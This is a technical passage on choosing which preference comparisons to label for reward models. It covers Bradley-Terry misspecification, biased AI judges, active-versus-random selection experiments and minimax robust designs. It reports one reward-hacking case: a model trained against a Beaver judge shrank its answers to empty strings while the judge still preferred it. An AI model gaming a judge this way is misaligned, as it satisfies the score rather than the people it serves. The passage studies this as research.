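With only two pairs, the model matches both exactly but gets the third badly wrong. It ranks the answers correctly when all three pairs are included, but gets every probability wrong. Starting from an equal split between A-C and B-C, the developer would have to give A-B about 16% of all labels before the model ranked A above B.

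More labels on the same pairs only make the developer more confident. With 10,000 labels on A-B and B-C, the usual 95% confidence interval for how often A beats C runs from 98.6% to 98.9%. With a million labels, the interval is a tenth as wide and still far from 60%.

Judges could behave like this if they apply different standards to different pairs. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that choices can be systematically inconsistent when items have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. For example, judges might compare A with B, and B with C, on accuracy, but if A is much longer than C, some might compare those two on length.

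### Why an optimal design skips the revealing pair

Suppose the developer has measured the first two win rates in a pilot and relies on the Bradley-Terry model to predict the third. The expected label variance p(1 − p) is then 0.09 for both A-B and B-C, but 0.012 for A-C.

With these numbers, the D-optimal design puts half the labels on A-B and half on B-C. Three scores have two free gaps, so by the equivalence theorem a design is optimal if the variance-weighted v is at most 2 for every pair. Under this design, it is exactly 2 for A-B and B-C and 0.54 for A-C. Only pairs that reach the limit of 2 can receive any budget, so A-C gets none.

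The figures don't have to be this extreme. The threshold from Kahle and colleagues' formulas, a gap of 1.06 points between neighbouring scores, also applies here and corresponds to a win rate of only about 74%.

Updating the design as labels arrive doesn't help either. New labels keep confirming the two 90% win rates, so the refitted model still predicts 98.8% for A-C and the design stays the same. Zhao and Jun's rule, which selects near ties, would also skip A-C once the confidence intervals were fairly short, because A-C has the largest estimated gap. Neither method gives a reason to collect labels on A-C, though even ten would probably expose the error.

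Dope would do better here because it leaves out the label variance. Its optimal design splits the budget evenly among the three pairs, which gives the right ranking. Using an estimate of p makes a design more efficient if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the design can leave pairs unchecked because of a bad estimate.

Unequal label counts can also reverse a ranking when the judges are perfectly consistent but the model has the wrong form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The language model has only one adjustable parameter, which can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. With ten labels on each pair, DPO learned to favour the second answer, the best one. With 50 labels on the first and third answers and five on each other pair, twice as many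 labels in total, it made the best answer the least likely of the three. Most of the 50 labels favoured the first answer over the third, so training raised the first answer's probability and lowered the second's.

### When judges disagree with each other

Most preference datasets combine labels from many people. Even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the combined labels generally don't, because an average of several logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups, who score three answers as follows:

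| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the pooled labels, Y beats X 50.2% of the time and beats Z 52.0% of the time. If one set of scores explained these choices, X would beat Z 51.8% of the time, but it actually does so 57.5% of the time.

X therefore beats Z more often than Y does, but loses slightly more often than it wins against Y, so its rank depends on how often Z appears. Shirali and colleagues draw both answers in each comparison at random, with X and Y equally common. The fit ranks Y first if Z makes up 2% of the draws and X first if Z makes up 4%. Spreading the comparisons evenly also puts X first, although Y has the higher average score. Group 2 likes Y five points more than Z, but a win rate can't exceed 100%, so much of the strength of that preference is lost.

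The choice of pairs can also give a few people a decisive influence. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose there is a popular answer, a plain one and a niche one. 97% of judges value these at 1, 0.2 and 0 respectively, while the other 3% value the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. The log odds that a judge chooses one answer over another are five times the difference in their values to that judge.

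In a direct comparison, the plain answer beats the niche one 71% of the time. Against the popular answer, the niche answer wins 3.6% of the time and the plain one 3.2%. A developer who compares every other answer with the popular one therefore ranks the niche answer above the plain one, although the plain answer's average value is more than six times as high. If the language model rarely produces the popular answer, training then pushes the model towards the niche answer.

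A D-optimal design would avoid this mistake. If it used the pooled win rates, it would use about half its labels to compare the plain answer with the niche one, because comparisons with the popular answer are so lopsided. A developer who always compares new answers with a strong baseline faces a greater risk. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that collects extra comparisons for new and highly ranked AI systems.

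In practice, a design usually takes p from the current reward model, which can miss disagreement among judges. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predict similar score gaps whether judges agree or disagree on a comparison, even when trained on every judge's label. A design that uses these predictions would treat a contested comparison as lopsided and buy too few labels for it.

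Differences in judges' instructions can have the same effect as differences between people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) used an Anthropic dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. On test pairs where one answer complied with a harmful request and the other was safe, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The mix of labels a developer buys therefore affects how the reward model trades helpfulness against safety.

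Disagreement among judges can't by itself explain the 90%, 90% and 60% in the first example. If each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores, the pooled win rates are the same as if judges drew complete rankings at random. C can rank above A only if B ranks above A or C ranks above B, and each of those happens 10% of the time. A would therefore beat C at least 80% of the time rather than 60%, so some judges must be using different standards for different pairs.

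### Can the target be made independent of the pairs?

In an ordinary fit, a pair's share of the labels determines both how precisely the developer knows its win rate and how much the pair counts in the final scores. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) separate these two roles in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*. The developer decides in advance how much each pair should count, estimates each win rate separately, and finds the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit those rates under the chosen weights. A correction step divides each label's prediction error by the probability that the design would select that pair, so labels on rarely chosen pairs count for more.

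Fixing the weights on the pairs makes the target stable, but a wrong model can still miss the true win rates. In the three-answer example, Roy and colleagues' target with equal weights is the fit to all three pairs, which predicts that A beats C 82% of the time. The true rate is 60%. Their sampling rule buys labels in proportion to p(1 − p). With the true win rates for p, it would spend 57% of the budget on A-C and 21% on each other pair. An ordinary fit to those labels would predict that A beats C 71% of the time, which is closer to the true rate than the target is.

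They prove that the method's regret falls at the best possible rate, 1/√n for n labels, up to logarithmic factors. That regret is measured with the target scores, so it doesn't include harm from the target being wrong. The proof requires every pair to have a positive chance of selection, which rules out the D-optimal design that never buys A-C. In simulations with 1,000 labels, including one in which the Bradley-Terry model was wrong, their sampling rule led to lower regret than uniform sampling when combined with a separate win-rate estimate for each pair. The simulations had three or five options, and estimating every pair separately would be much harder with thousands of written answers.

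Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, fits no scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other allowed mixture beats in direct comparisons. It uses each pair's own win rate, so the number of labels a pair gets affects only how precisely that rate is estimated. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case loss of average value doesn't depend on how the developer samples the pairs, as long as every pair can be chosen. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, the best available policy is on average at most about 2.3 times as good as the one Nash learning finds. RLHF has no such limit under some choices of pairs.

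Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend this guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once. They also show that active selection can keep the guarantee with fewer labels. Their method draws one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other at random. With ten candidate answers, its bound requires a fifth as many labels as uniform sampling. The method can give different groups different answers, but the developer has to know which groups each user belongs to.

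### When a wrong model still ranks answers correctly

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models can aim just to put answers in the right order, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong. A correct order is enough for a developer who only picks the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, because training usually weighs a higher score against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. With all three pairs in the first example, the fitted order is correct, but the fitted gap between A and C is almost four times what their real win rate implies.

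The learned ranking depends on both people's preferences and how the pairs are sampled. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the developer samples pairs uniformly, the fitted model ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average win rate against all the others, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is right. They also show that this ranking matches the ranking by people's average utility if opinions about every answer vary independently and in the same way. The two can differ if a few people care far more about one answer than everyone else does. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns not to mention grants for low-income students because most of its users are too wealthy to need them.

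Uniform sampling also gives the right order under strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. Weak transitivity isn't enough, because it only requires A to beat C more than half the time. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. B has the highest average win rate, so the fit ranks it first, even though A usually beats both B and C.

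Even under strong transitivity, a developer who chooses the pairs selectively can get the wrong ranking. Suppose the true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D, and the better answer wins 90% of the time in every pair, however far apart the two are. If the developer buys comparisons only for A-D, C-D and B-C, the fit puts A and C 2.2 points above D, and B another 2.2 points above C. It therefore ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 90% of the time, although A actually beats B 90% of the time.

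The Bradley-Terry model can predict real results fairly well even when its assumptions fail. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all of them. Yet Elo ratings, which update Bradley-Terry scores after each result, often predicted the next result better than more flexible models. In Chatbot Arena, Elo's average prediction loss was 0.6607, compared with 0.6619 for a method that estimated each pair's win rate separately. Tang and colleagues explain that there is less to estimate in a simple model, which helps when each player has few results. A more flexible model did better on the card game Hearthstone, where 27 players had about 4,600 games each.

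However, the next result in these datasets comes from much the same matchmaking as the earlier ones, so predicting it well is only weak evidence that the model is accurate for pairs that rarely meet. Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can fail to give a consistent ranking under arbitrary matchmaking, even if the true preferences are transitive. The model's good record is therefore less reassuring for a developer who concentrates the budget on a few selected pairs and then uses the reward on all the others.

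## What do experiments on language-model feedback show?

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on labels drawn from the assumed preference model. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 instead used labels from people, or from AI models that the fitted reward model could only approximate. The results are mixed. In a large test on people's real choices, D-optimal selection was no more accurate than random selection. The largest reported gains come from studies in which the same AI model supplied the labels and scored the results.

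### How selection can unbalance a judge's errors

Using a cheap AI judge to label the comparisons a design selects can fail, even if the judge's labels and people's labels led to the same reward model on an earlier sample. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. The design changes the mix of comparisons, so errors that cancelled in the original sample may no longer cancel.

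One of their simulations has a single feature, which we can think of as length, and three kinds of comparison, in which the first answer shown is 3 units longer than the second, 2 units longer, or 1 unit shorter. People don't care about length and choose each answer half the time, so the true weight on length is zero. The judge chooses the first answer 60% of the time in every comparison.

In a Bradley-Terry fit to the judge's labels, the pull away from the true weight is

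Σ wᵢδᵢzᵢ

where wᵢ is a comparison's share of the labels, δᵢ is the judge's probability minus people's, and zᵢ is the feature difference. Here δ is always 0.1, so the pull depends only on the mix:

| Shares of the three kinds (3 longer, 2 longer, 1 shorter) | Pull | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 0 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The last row is the D-optimal design for this one-feature model. The judge behaves identically in all three rows, but only the first mix gives the right reward. A developer could remove this bias by showing every pair in both orders, but that wouldn't help with a judge that favours bulleted lists, for example.

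Du and colleagues add that ordinary calibration, which makes the judge's stated probabilities right on average, doesn't guarantee that the errors cancel even in the original sample.

### A design that allows for biased judges

Their remedy is nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), which estimates the human reward and the judge's bias together. NAOD models the log odds that the judge prefers the first answer as θᵀz + aᵀu, where u contains features that predict the judge's bias and a contains their unknown weights. Human labels follow the ordinary model without the aᵀu term, so even a modest number of them helps separate reward from bias.

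NAOD counts only the information about θ that remains after the bias has been estimated:

A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ

A is the information about the reward weights, D is the information about the bias weights, and C measures how much the two overlap. The method also gives more weight to errors in θ that would change the language model's behaviour most.

In the length example, a design that ignores the overlap puts as many labels as it can on the gap of 3. The longer answer then nearly always comes first, so the labels can't show whether the judge favors longer answers or those that come first. NAOD puts roughly half the labels on the gap of 3 and half on the gap of −1, so the longer answer comes first in about half the comparisons.

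Du and colleagues simulated this case 6,000 times at each of four budgets. The design that ignored the overlap had about 2.7 times NAOD's loss and twice the loss of random selection. The final fit used the same correct model of the judge's bias for all three designs, so the whole difference came from which comparisons each design selected. Ferrini and Scarpa had found a similar reversal in simulated choice surveys.

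### The test on Chatbot Arena

For a test on real data, Du and colleagues used an archive of 49,635 usable Chatbot Arena comparisons that included people's choices and the judgements of 17 AI judges. They ran all 15 combinations of five human-label budgets, from 32 to 512 labels, and three judge-label budgets, from 256 to 1,024, on 15 random splits of the data. The reward model had only two features, which they derived from a language model's embeddings.

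Their main measure was regret against a reference, a reward model fitted to separate human labels. Regret reflects how far the final policy is from the one the reference would produce. They also scored predictions of people's choices on held-out comparisons, giving half credit for ties. The cross-entropy column is the average penalty for the predicted probabilities, and a model that always predicts 50% would score 0.693.

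| Selection | Regret (thousandths) | Cross-entropy | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 0.6752 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.22% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.19% |
| NAOD without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 0.6705 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection but was very slightly less accurate on people's real choices. NAOD was 0.05 percentage points more accurate than random selection, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.17, so that difference could easily be chance.

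Du and colleagues point out that accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, while cross-entropy also rewards better probabilities. D-optimal selection improved cross-entropy by only 0.0024. Another reason is that the reference uses the same two features as the models under test, so both miss any preference those features can't express. A design can therefore bring the fit much closer to the reference but not much closer to people's preferences.

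Entropy selection, which collects labels for the comparisons that are hardest to predict under the current model, did worse than collecting no new labels. This is probably because these comparisons all have θᵀz near zero, so their labels help estimate the direction of θ but give little information about its size.

NAOD's advantage over D-optimal selection was largest with the smallest budgets and clearly above zero in 7 of the 15 combinations. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human labels, D-optimal selection had slightly lower average regret. The bias adjustment helped mostly with poor judges. It reduced regret by 4.0 thousandths for the base version of Llama 3 8B, whose bias overlapped heavily with the reward features, but made no real difference for the tuned 70B version.

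The budgets exclude 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both people and judges, that Du and colleagues used to learn the features and the judges' biases. A developer who already had that many human labels could just use the reference model. The experiment compares the designs fairly, but it doesn't show that NAOD would save a developer money.

### When the bias is poorly learned

NAOD depends on knowing which features predict the judge's bias. In another simulation, Du and colleagues estimated this from a limited number of earlier comparisons, each with one human label and one judge label. They then bought 960 new labels from the judge and 960 from people. This table compares NAOD with the same design without the bias adjustment, and positive numbers mean that NAOD did worse:

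| Earlier comparisons | Difference in loss, times 960 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 | 1.12 to 2.05 |
| 480 | +0.77 | 0.38 to 1.17 |
| 960 | −0.04 | −0.24 to 0.16 |
| 1,920 | −0.45 | −0.54 to −0.35 |

If the bias features were known exactly, the difference would be about −0.71. NAOD therefore needed roughly as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels to break even.

The reversal follows from how each design uses the judge. NAOD estimates the weight on length by comparing the judge's choices at a gap of 3 with those at a gap of −1, using an estimated ratio between the biases at the two gaps. If that ratio is wrong, part of the bias ends up in the weight on length. The unadjusted design gets so little usable information from the judge that its fit depends more on the human labels, which don't have this bias.

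Du and colleagues prove that the expected loss is approximately Φ/n + C/m, where n is the number of new judge labels, m is the number of earlier comparisons, and Φ and C depend on the design. NAOD makes Φ small but can make C larger, and buying more new labels doesn't reduce C/m. The Arena test had at least eight times as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels, so the reduction in Φ/n probably outweighed any increase in C/m by a wide margin.

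### Early gains that fade

Zhao and Jun also tested selection on human labels from the Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless answers, fitting a linear reward to fixed embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They collected labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early on but then struggled to improve, while selecting the closest calls lagged at first and caught up later. Their own greedy rule, which combines the two ideas, was the most accurate.

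Zhao and Jun say the slowdown occurs because D-optimal selection doesn't use the labels it has collected. Model error would produce a similar pattern, because bias outweighs variance once labels are plentiful, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Zhao and Jun also simulated an exactly linear reward, but they measured how many pairs each method could order confidently, not accuracy on new pairs.

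Another experiment tested whether better reward models would pick better answers. For each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model chose one of eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and two other reward models scored the choice. The greedy rule did better on average than every alternative. Its lead over D-optimal selection was fairly small, and some of the experiment's confidence intervals included zero.

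### When random selection won

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more negative result. Oh and colleagues studied online DPO, in which a language model keeps generating new answers, an AI judge labels some pairs of answers, and the model trains on those labels. They tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The judges were three open reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. They gave random and active selection the same label budget and 625 training steps, and ran each setting with three random seeds.

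The active method first picks the prompts on which the language model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. This is very different from D-optimal selection, because the rule can select many similar pairs and favors pairs whose labels are nearly certain in advance if the estimates are right.

The main measure was the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those from before this training. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and language model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. When GPT-5 itself was the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a win rate of 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection, which is no better than before training. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, a smaller Qwen model reached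 85% with random selection and 66% with active selection.

Active selection was also slower than random selection, taking 181 seconds instead of 9 for each cycle of selecting, labelling and training. At a few dollars per GPU-hour, the extra three minutes cost less than a dollar. This is trivial if the cycle saves even a few human labels, but it is a serious drawback if an AI judge supplies labels for less than a cent each.

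Oh and colleagues found one kind of setting where active selection seemed to help. When they trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with the Beaver judge, random selection reduced its accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, while active selection left it unchanged. With the DeBERTa judge, average accuracy fell by 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 points with active selection. However, results varied widely between runs. For Beaver, the spread is about what we would see if one run out of three had collapsed.

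Active selection didn't reliably prevent collapse either. On instruction following with the DeBERTa judge, Llama 3.2 3B gained 1.1 points with random selection and lost 9.4 with active selection. With only three seeds per setting, it's hard to tell whether active selection helps prevent collapse or the difference in collapses is due to chance.

### Studies that found large gains

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a method much closer to optimal design. Rather than assuming a reward that is linear in fixed features, it describes each answer by the gradient of the language model's implicit reward, which shows how the reward would change if training adjusted the model's parameters. It then selects the pair whose gradient difference is least well covered by earlier selections, as measured by the prediction variance v(z) with gradients in place of features.

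Lin and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, using language models with 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the method selected 50 of them for labeling. These labels led to higher-scoring answers than labels chosen at random or by two earlier active methods. They note that the methods tend to perform more similarly when the data are very noisy or the language model is larger.

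The method also had to scale every gradient to the same length. Without this step, an answer's length influenced whether the method selected it, and results on the question-answering task were worse.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest gains in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every pair. The method requested a label for the pair on which these predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an ordinary offline method that used 200,000.

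Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. They got this figure by extending the offline method's curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, so it is much less certain than the tenfold saving.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, selecting prompts by preference variance also beat random selection. It outperformed a simpler rule based on reward gaps even when the reward models used to select the prompts had only 1 or 3 billion parameters.

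### Why do the results disagree?

The answer depends partly on the selection rule, because "active selection" covers very different ones. Oh and colleagues adapted theirs from a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also tested that method, which did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama 2. Entropy selection failed in the Arena test too, and in Zhao and Jun's simulation, choosing the closest comparisons left many directions in feature space with few labels. Rules that select for uncertainty without accounting for feature coverage seem unreliable. Oh and colleagues' result is evidence against one such rule, but it has little bearing on D-optimal designs.

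The studies also differ in who supplied the labels and who scored the results:

| Study | Labels from | Results scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | AI judges and people | A fitted reference and people's choices |
| Zhao and Jun | People | People's choices and two reward models |
| Oh and colleagues | AI judges | AI judges and standard benchmarks |
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model |
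| Asghari and colleagues | A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same simulator |
| Guo and colleagues | Mostly a reward model | Two alignment benchmarks |

If the same model provides the labels and the scores, its biases count as correct preferences. Selection may then help the language model learn those biases faster, and the score will go up. In an extreme example from Oh and colleagues, Gemma 2B's answers grew shorter during training with the Beaver judge until all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

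But simulated labels aren't the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues found gains on separate benchmarks, and Oh and colleagues found none even though AI judges supplied both the labels and the win rates. Asghari and colleagues also used a harder test than labels drawn from the fitted model. Their simulator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but its rewards come from a much larger language model than the one being trained, so the fitted reward function probably has somewhat the wrong form.

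The choice of baseline explains part of the tenfold saving. The offline method generates all its answers with the original language model, while the active method keeps updating the model and collects labels on the updated model's newest answers. Comparing the active method with Asghari and colleagues' own online method is a fairer test of selection, because the online method updates the model in much the same way but picks two of the 16 answers at random. They report that online learning and selection each greatly improve efficiency, and the tenfold figure combines both effects.

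The gain from selecting pairs also depends on the pool. Asghari and colleagues show a prompt about the sentiment of a comment for which two of the answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A label for that pair is almost worthless, and random selection will sometimes pick it, so selection can help more when the pool has many such pairs. Oh and colleagues suspect that the newest answers of a modern language model are informative enough for random pairs to work well. But Asghari and colleagues also drew their pairs from the newest answers and still report large gains from selection, so this can't be the full explanation.

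### Has anyone isolated the effect of a wrong model?

Du and colleagues come closest, in a simulation with two reward features and a judge who chooses the first answer 60% of the time when people are indifferent. They bought 3,840 labels from the judge and as many from people, and changed only how the model represented the judge's bias. The losses below are multiplied by 3,840:

| Model of the judge | Loss the model predicts | Actual loss |
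|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.39 | 27.6 |
| Constant bias (correct) | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Any bias at all | 4.00 | 4.02 |

The model that ignored the judge's bias predicted the smallest loss, but its actual loss was 70 times as large as predicted. The model in the last row is flexible enough to attribute everything the judge does to bias, so it effectively learns the reward from the human labels alone. Treating the judge's labels as unbiased therefore led to about seven times the loss of discarding them.

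Part of this damage comes from the design. When the model ignores the bias, the optimal design puts most of the judge's labels on the largest feature gaps. By the same formulas, spreading the labels evenly over the six kinds of comparison in the simulation would give an actual loss of about 18, and the optimal design's actual loss is about 50% higher. Someone relying on the wrong model would still choose the optimal design, because the model would predict a loss of 0.39 for it and 0.71 for the even spread.

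This calculation covers only a biased judge, and none of these experiments includes a similar one for a reward of the wrong form. Lin and colleagues suggest that an earlier method, APO, performed inconsistently because it assumes a linear reward, but their version of APO also didn't generate new answers during training, so either difference could explain its results.

The tests on human labels may also understate how fragile optimal designs are. In the Arena experiment, a design could select each comparison only once, and the Anthropic dataset has one recorded choice per pair. A textbook D-optimal design can put half its labels on a single comparison, but in the Arena test it had to spread them over hundreds. That restriction probably protected it from some of the errors that concentrated designs are prone to.

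A direct test would compare optimal and random selection on the same pool, with the same features and budget, once using people's labels and once using labels simulated from a model fitted to those people's labels. If the optimal design's advantage were smaller with people's labels, the difference would measure how much of the advantage is lost when the model is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues ran the simulated comparison on the Anthropic prompts, but didn't repeat it with new labels from people.

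## Which designs protect against an unknown model error?

A developer who doubts the reward model but can't say how it is wrong has three main options. Minimax designs limit the damage from any model error up to a stated size. Other designs allow for particular extra terms, such as a curved effect of length. Random designs choose which answers to label by chance, often with a correction in the fit. All three give up some of the precision that an optimal design would have if the model were right.

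### Splitting the budget between two designs

The simplest protection is to mix the optimal design with an even spread. Suppose the developer takes the earlier line of 40 answers, puts half the ratings on the two ends and spreads the other half evenly over all 40. Each end answer then gets 26.25% of the ratings and every other answer gets 1.25%. By Wiens's formulas, the total prediction variance V rises from 54 under the optimal design to 61, while the maximum bias B falls from 20 to 5.8.

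B falls so fast because, for this design, it equals 40 times the sum of the squared shares. Nearly halving an end answer's share therefore cuts its contribution to B by almost three quarters.

The mixture also helps against the quadratic bend. The avoidable bias depends on how far q, the average of x² over the ratings, lies above 1/3. Mixing lowers q from 1 to 2/3, which halves the distance and removes 75% of the avoidable squared bias. With σ = 1 and a bend of 0.1, the average squared error is:

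| Ratings | Two-ended design | Half and half | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0187 | 0.0170 | 0.0209 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0035 | 0.0029 |
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |

The mixture is the best of the three designs when nb²/σ² is between 0.5 and 4.5. Above that range, the even spread performs best, but the mixture comes much closer to matching it than the two-ended design does.

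The tradeoff is less attractive for comparisons, which have no intercept. If judges report score gaps, the same mixture raises V from 14 to 21 but lowers B only from 7 to 4.3.

### Minimax designs

A minimax design minimises a weighted sum of the two quantities:

(1 − ν)V + νB

The weight ν equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the noise variance and τ² is n times the largest total squared model error that the developer wants to guard against. At ν = 0 the solution is the design with the smallest total variance, and at ν = 1 it is the even spread.

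Huber solved the straight-line case in 1975. The best density of ratings at x is proportional to x² − t wherever that is positive, and zero elsewhere. When ν is small, t is close to 1 and all the ratings are near the ends. As ν grows, t falls and the unrated gap in the middle shrinks. Once t is negative, every answer gets some ratings, and the density flattens towards the even spread as t falls further.

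Minimising the weighted sum on the 40-answer line gives shares of the same shape. This table compares two of these designs with the simpler ones:

| Design | V | B | Avoidable squared bias left, quadratic bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-ended | 54.0 | 20 | 100% |
| Minimax, ν = 0.30 | 55.6 | 5.8 | 71% |
| Half and half | 60.8 | 5.8 | 25% |
| Minimax, ν = 0.81 | 60.7 | 2.1 | 25% |
| Even spread | 80.0 | 1 | 0% |

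The minimax design at ν = 0.30 has the same maximum bias as the half-and-half mixture, but its variance is 3% above the minimum, compared with 13% for the mixture. It gives the five answers nearest each end about 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 1% of the ratings, and leaves the other 30 unrated. At ν = 0.81, the minimax design has the same variance as the mixture and about a third of its maximum bias.

Wiens proved in 2025 that every minimax design has the least variance of any design that meets its bias limit, and the least maximum bias of any design that meets its variance limit. If another design had no more bias and less variance, its weighted sum would be smaller, so the first design could not have been minimax. A developer can therefore start by deciding how much extra variance to accept. Accepting about 5% more than the minimum reduces B from 20 to about 4.

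The last column of the table shows that the minimax design at ν = 0.30 leaves 71% of the avoidable bias from a smooth bend, although it cuts the worst case by more than two thirds. Large errors at one or two answers cause the worst case, and spreading the ratings over a few neighbours reduces their effect with little increase in variance. But a smooth bend affects all the neighbours alike. For a symmetric design, both the variance of the fitted line and the bias from a quadratic bend depend only on q, so the developer can't reduce that bias without increasing the variance. A developer who expects smooth errors should choose a larger ν than they would from the worst-case figures alone.

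### Choosing the weight and computing the design

With realistic budgets, ν is usually close to 1. Suppose σ = 1, the developer buys 1,000 ratings, and the root-mean-square model error is 0.05 per answer. Then τ² is 1,000 × 40 × 0.0025 = 100 and ν is 0.99. The minimax design gives each end answer only about 1.5 times as many ratings as each middle one, which is nearly the even spread.

The protection a given ν provides also depends on the size of the pool, because V is summed over all the candidates while B for an even spread is always 1. With 40 answers, a design at ν = 0.5 rates 14, or 35%. With 2,000 answers on the same line, it would rate only about 5%. Hu and Wiens (2026) write in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* that experimenters quite typically choose ν = 0.5. In a large pool, that choice gives little protection.

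For finite pools, Wiens builds the design one point at a time, before collecting any labels:

1. Start from a design that can estimate every weight.
2. For each candidate, calculate how much the weighted sum would fall if the design included one more label there.
3. Add the candidate with the largest reduction, and repeat until the shares settle.
4. Multiply the shares by the budget, round every number up, and remove the least useful labels one by one until the total is right.

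The choice of rounding method in step 4 matters. Wiens found that a common method often led to large increases in the loss for a quadratic fitted to only 14 measurements. The examples are also small. Hu and Wiens's two-feature example has 121 candidates, so it's unclear how well the search would work with dozens of features and thousands of comparisons.

Hu and Wiens extend the theory to M-estimators, which limit the influence of outlying labels on the fit. They prove that, with many labels, the minimax designs for least squares are also minimax for these estimators, apart from a change in ν. With normal noise and a standard family of M-estimators, that change is at most about 0.11. Even when they made the two values of ν differ as much as possible, the least-squares and M-estimator designs on 20 points were identical after rounding, for both linear and cubic models. A developer can therefore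 choose the design before choosing the estimator.

This extension protects against occasional wild ratings but not against a biased judge. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric around zero, so it doesn't cover a judge who consistently adds points for length. The proof is also for numerical ratings. A comparison has only two possible labels, so the nearest thing to an outlier is a judge who picks the wrong answer in an obvious case.

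Minimax designs bound only the average squared error over the pool, so the error on one answer can still be large. The bound also holds only if the total model error is no larger than the developer assumed.

### Planning for particular extra terms

A developer who can name the likely mistakes can specify a set of candidate models and look for a design that is efficient for all of them, an approach that Agboto, Li and Nachtsheim describe in *Robust Experimental Designs*. Läuter in 1974 and Cook and Nachtsheim in 1982 did this by averaging a design criterion over the candidate models.

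In the rating example, the candidate models could be a straight line and a quadratic, weighted equally. Dividing each model's log determinant by its number of parameters puts the two on the same scale. The design with the best average puts 7/18 of the ratings at each end and 2/9 in the middle. If the line is right, this design is 88% as efficient as the two-ended design, so it needs about 13% more ratings. If the quadratic is right, it is 97% as efficient as the best design for a quadratic, whereas the two-ended design can't estimate a quadratic.

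The number of candidate models grows quickly. A reward with 36 features and a possible squared term for each has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, versions. DuMouchel and Jones avoided this problem in 1994 by using one large model with two kinds of term. Ruggoo and Vandebroek (2003), in *Two-stage designs robust to model uncertainty*, describe the method. Primary terms are ones the developer is sure to fit. Potential terms are ones that may matter, and their coefficients get a normal prior with mean zero. The design then maximises the determinant of

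XᵀX + K/s²

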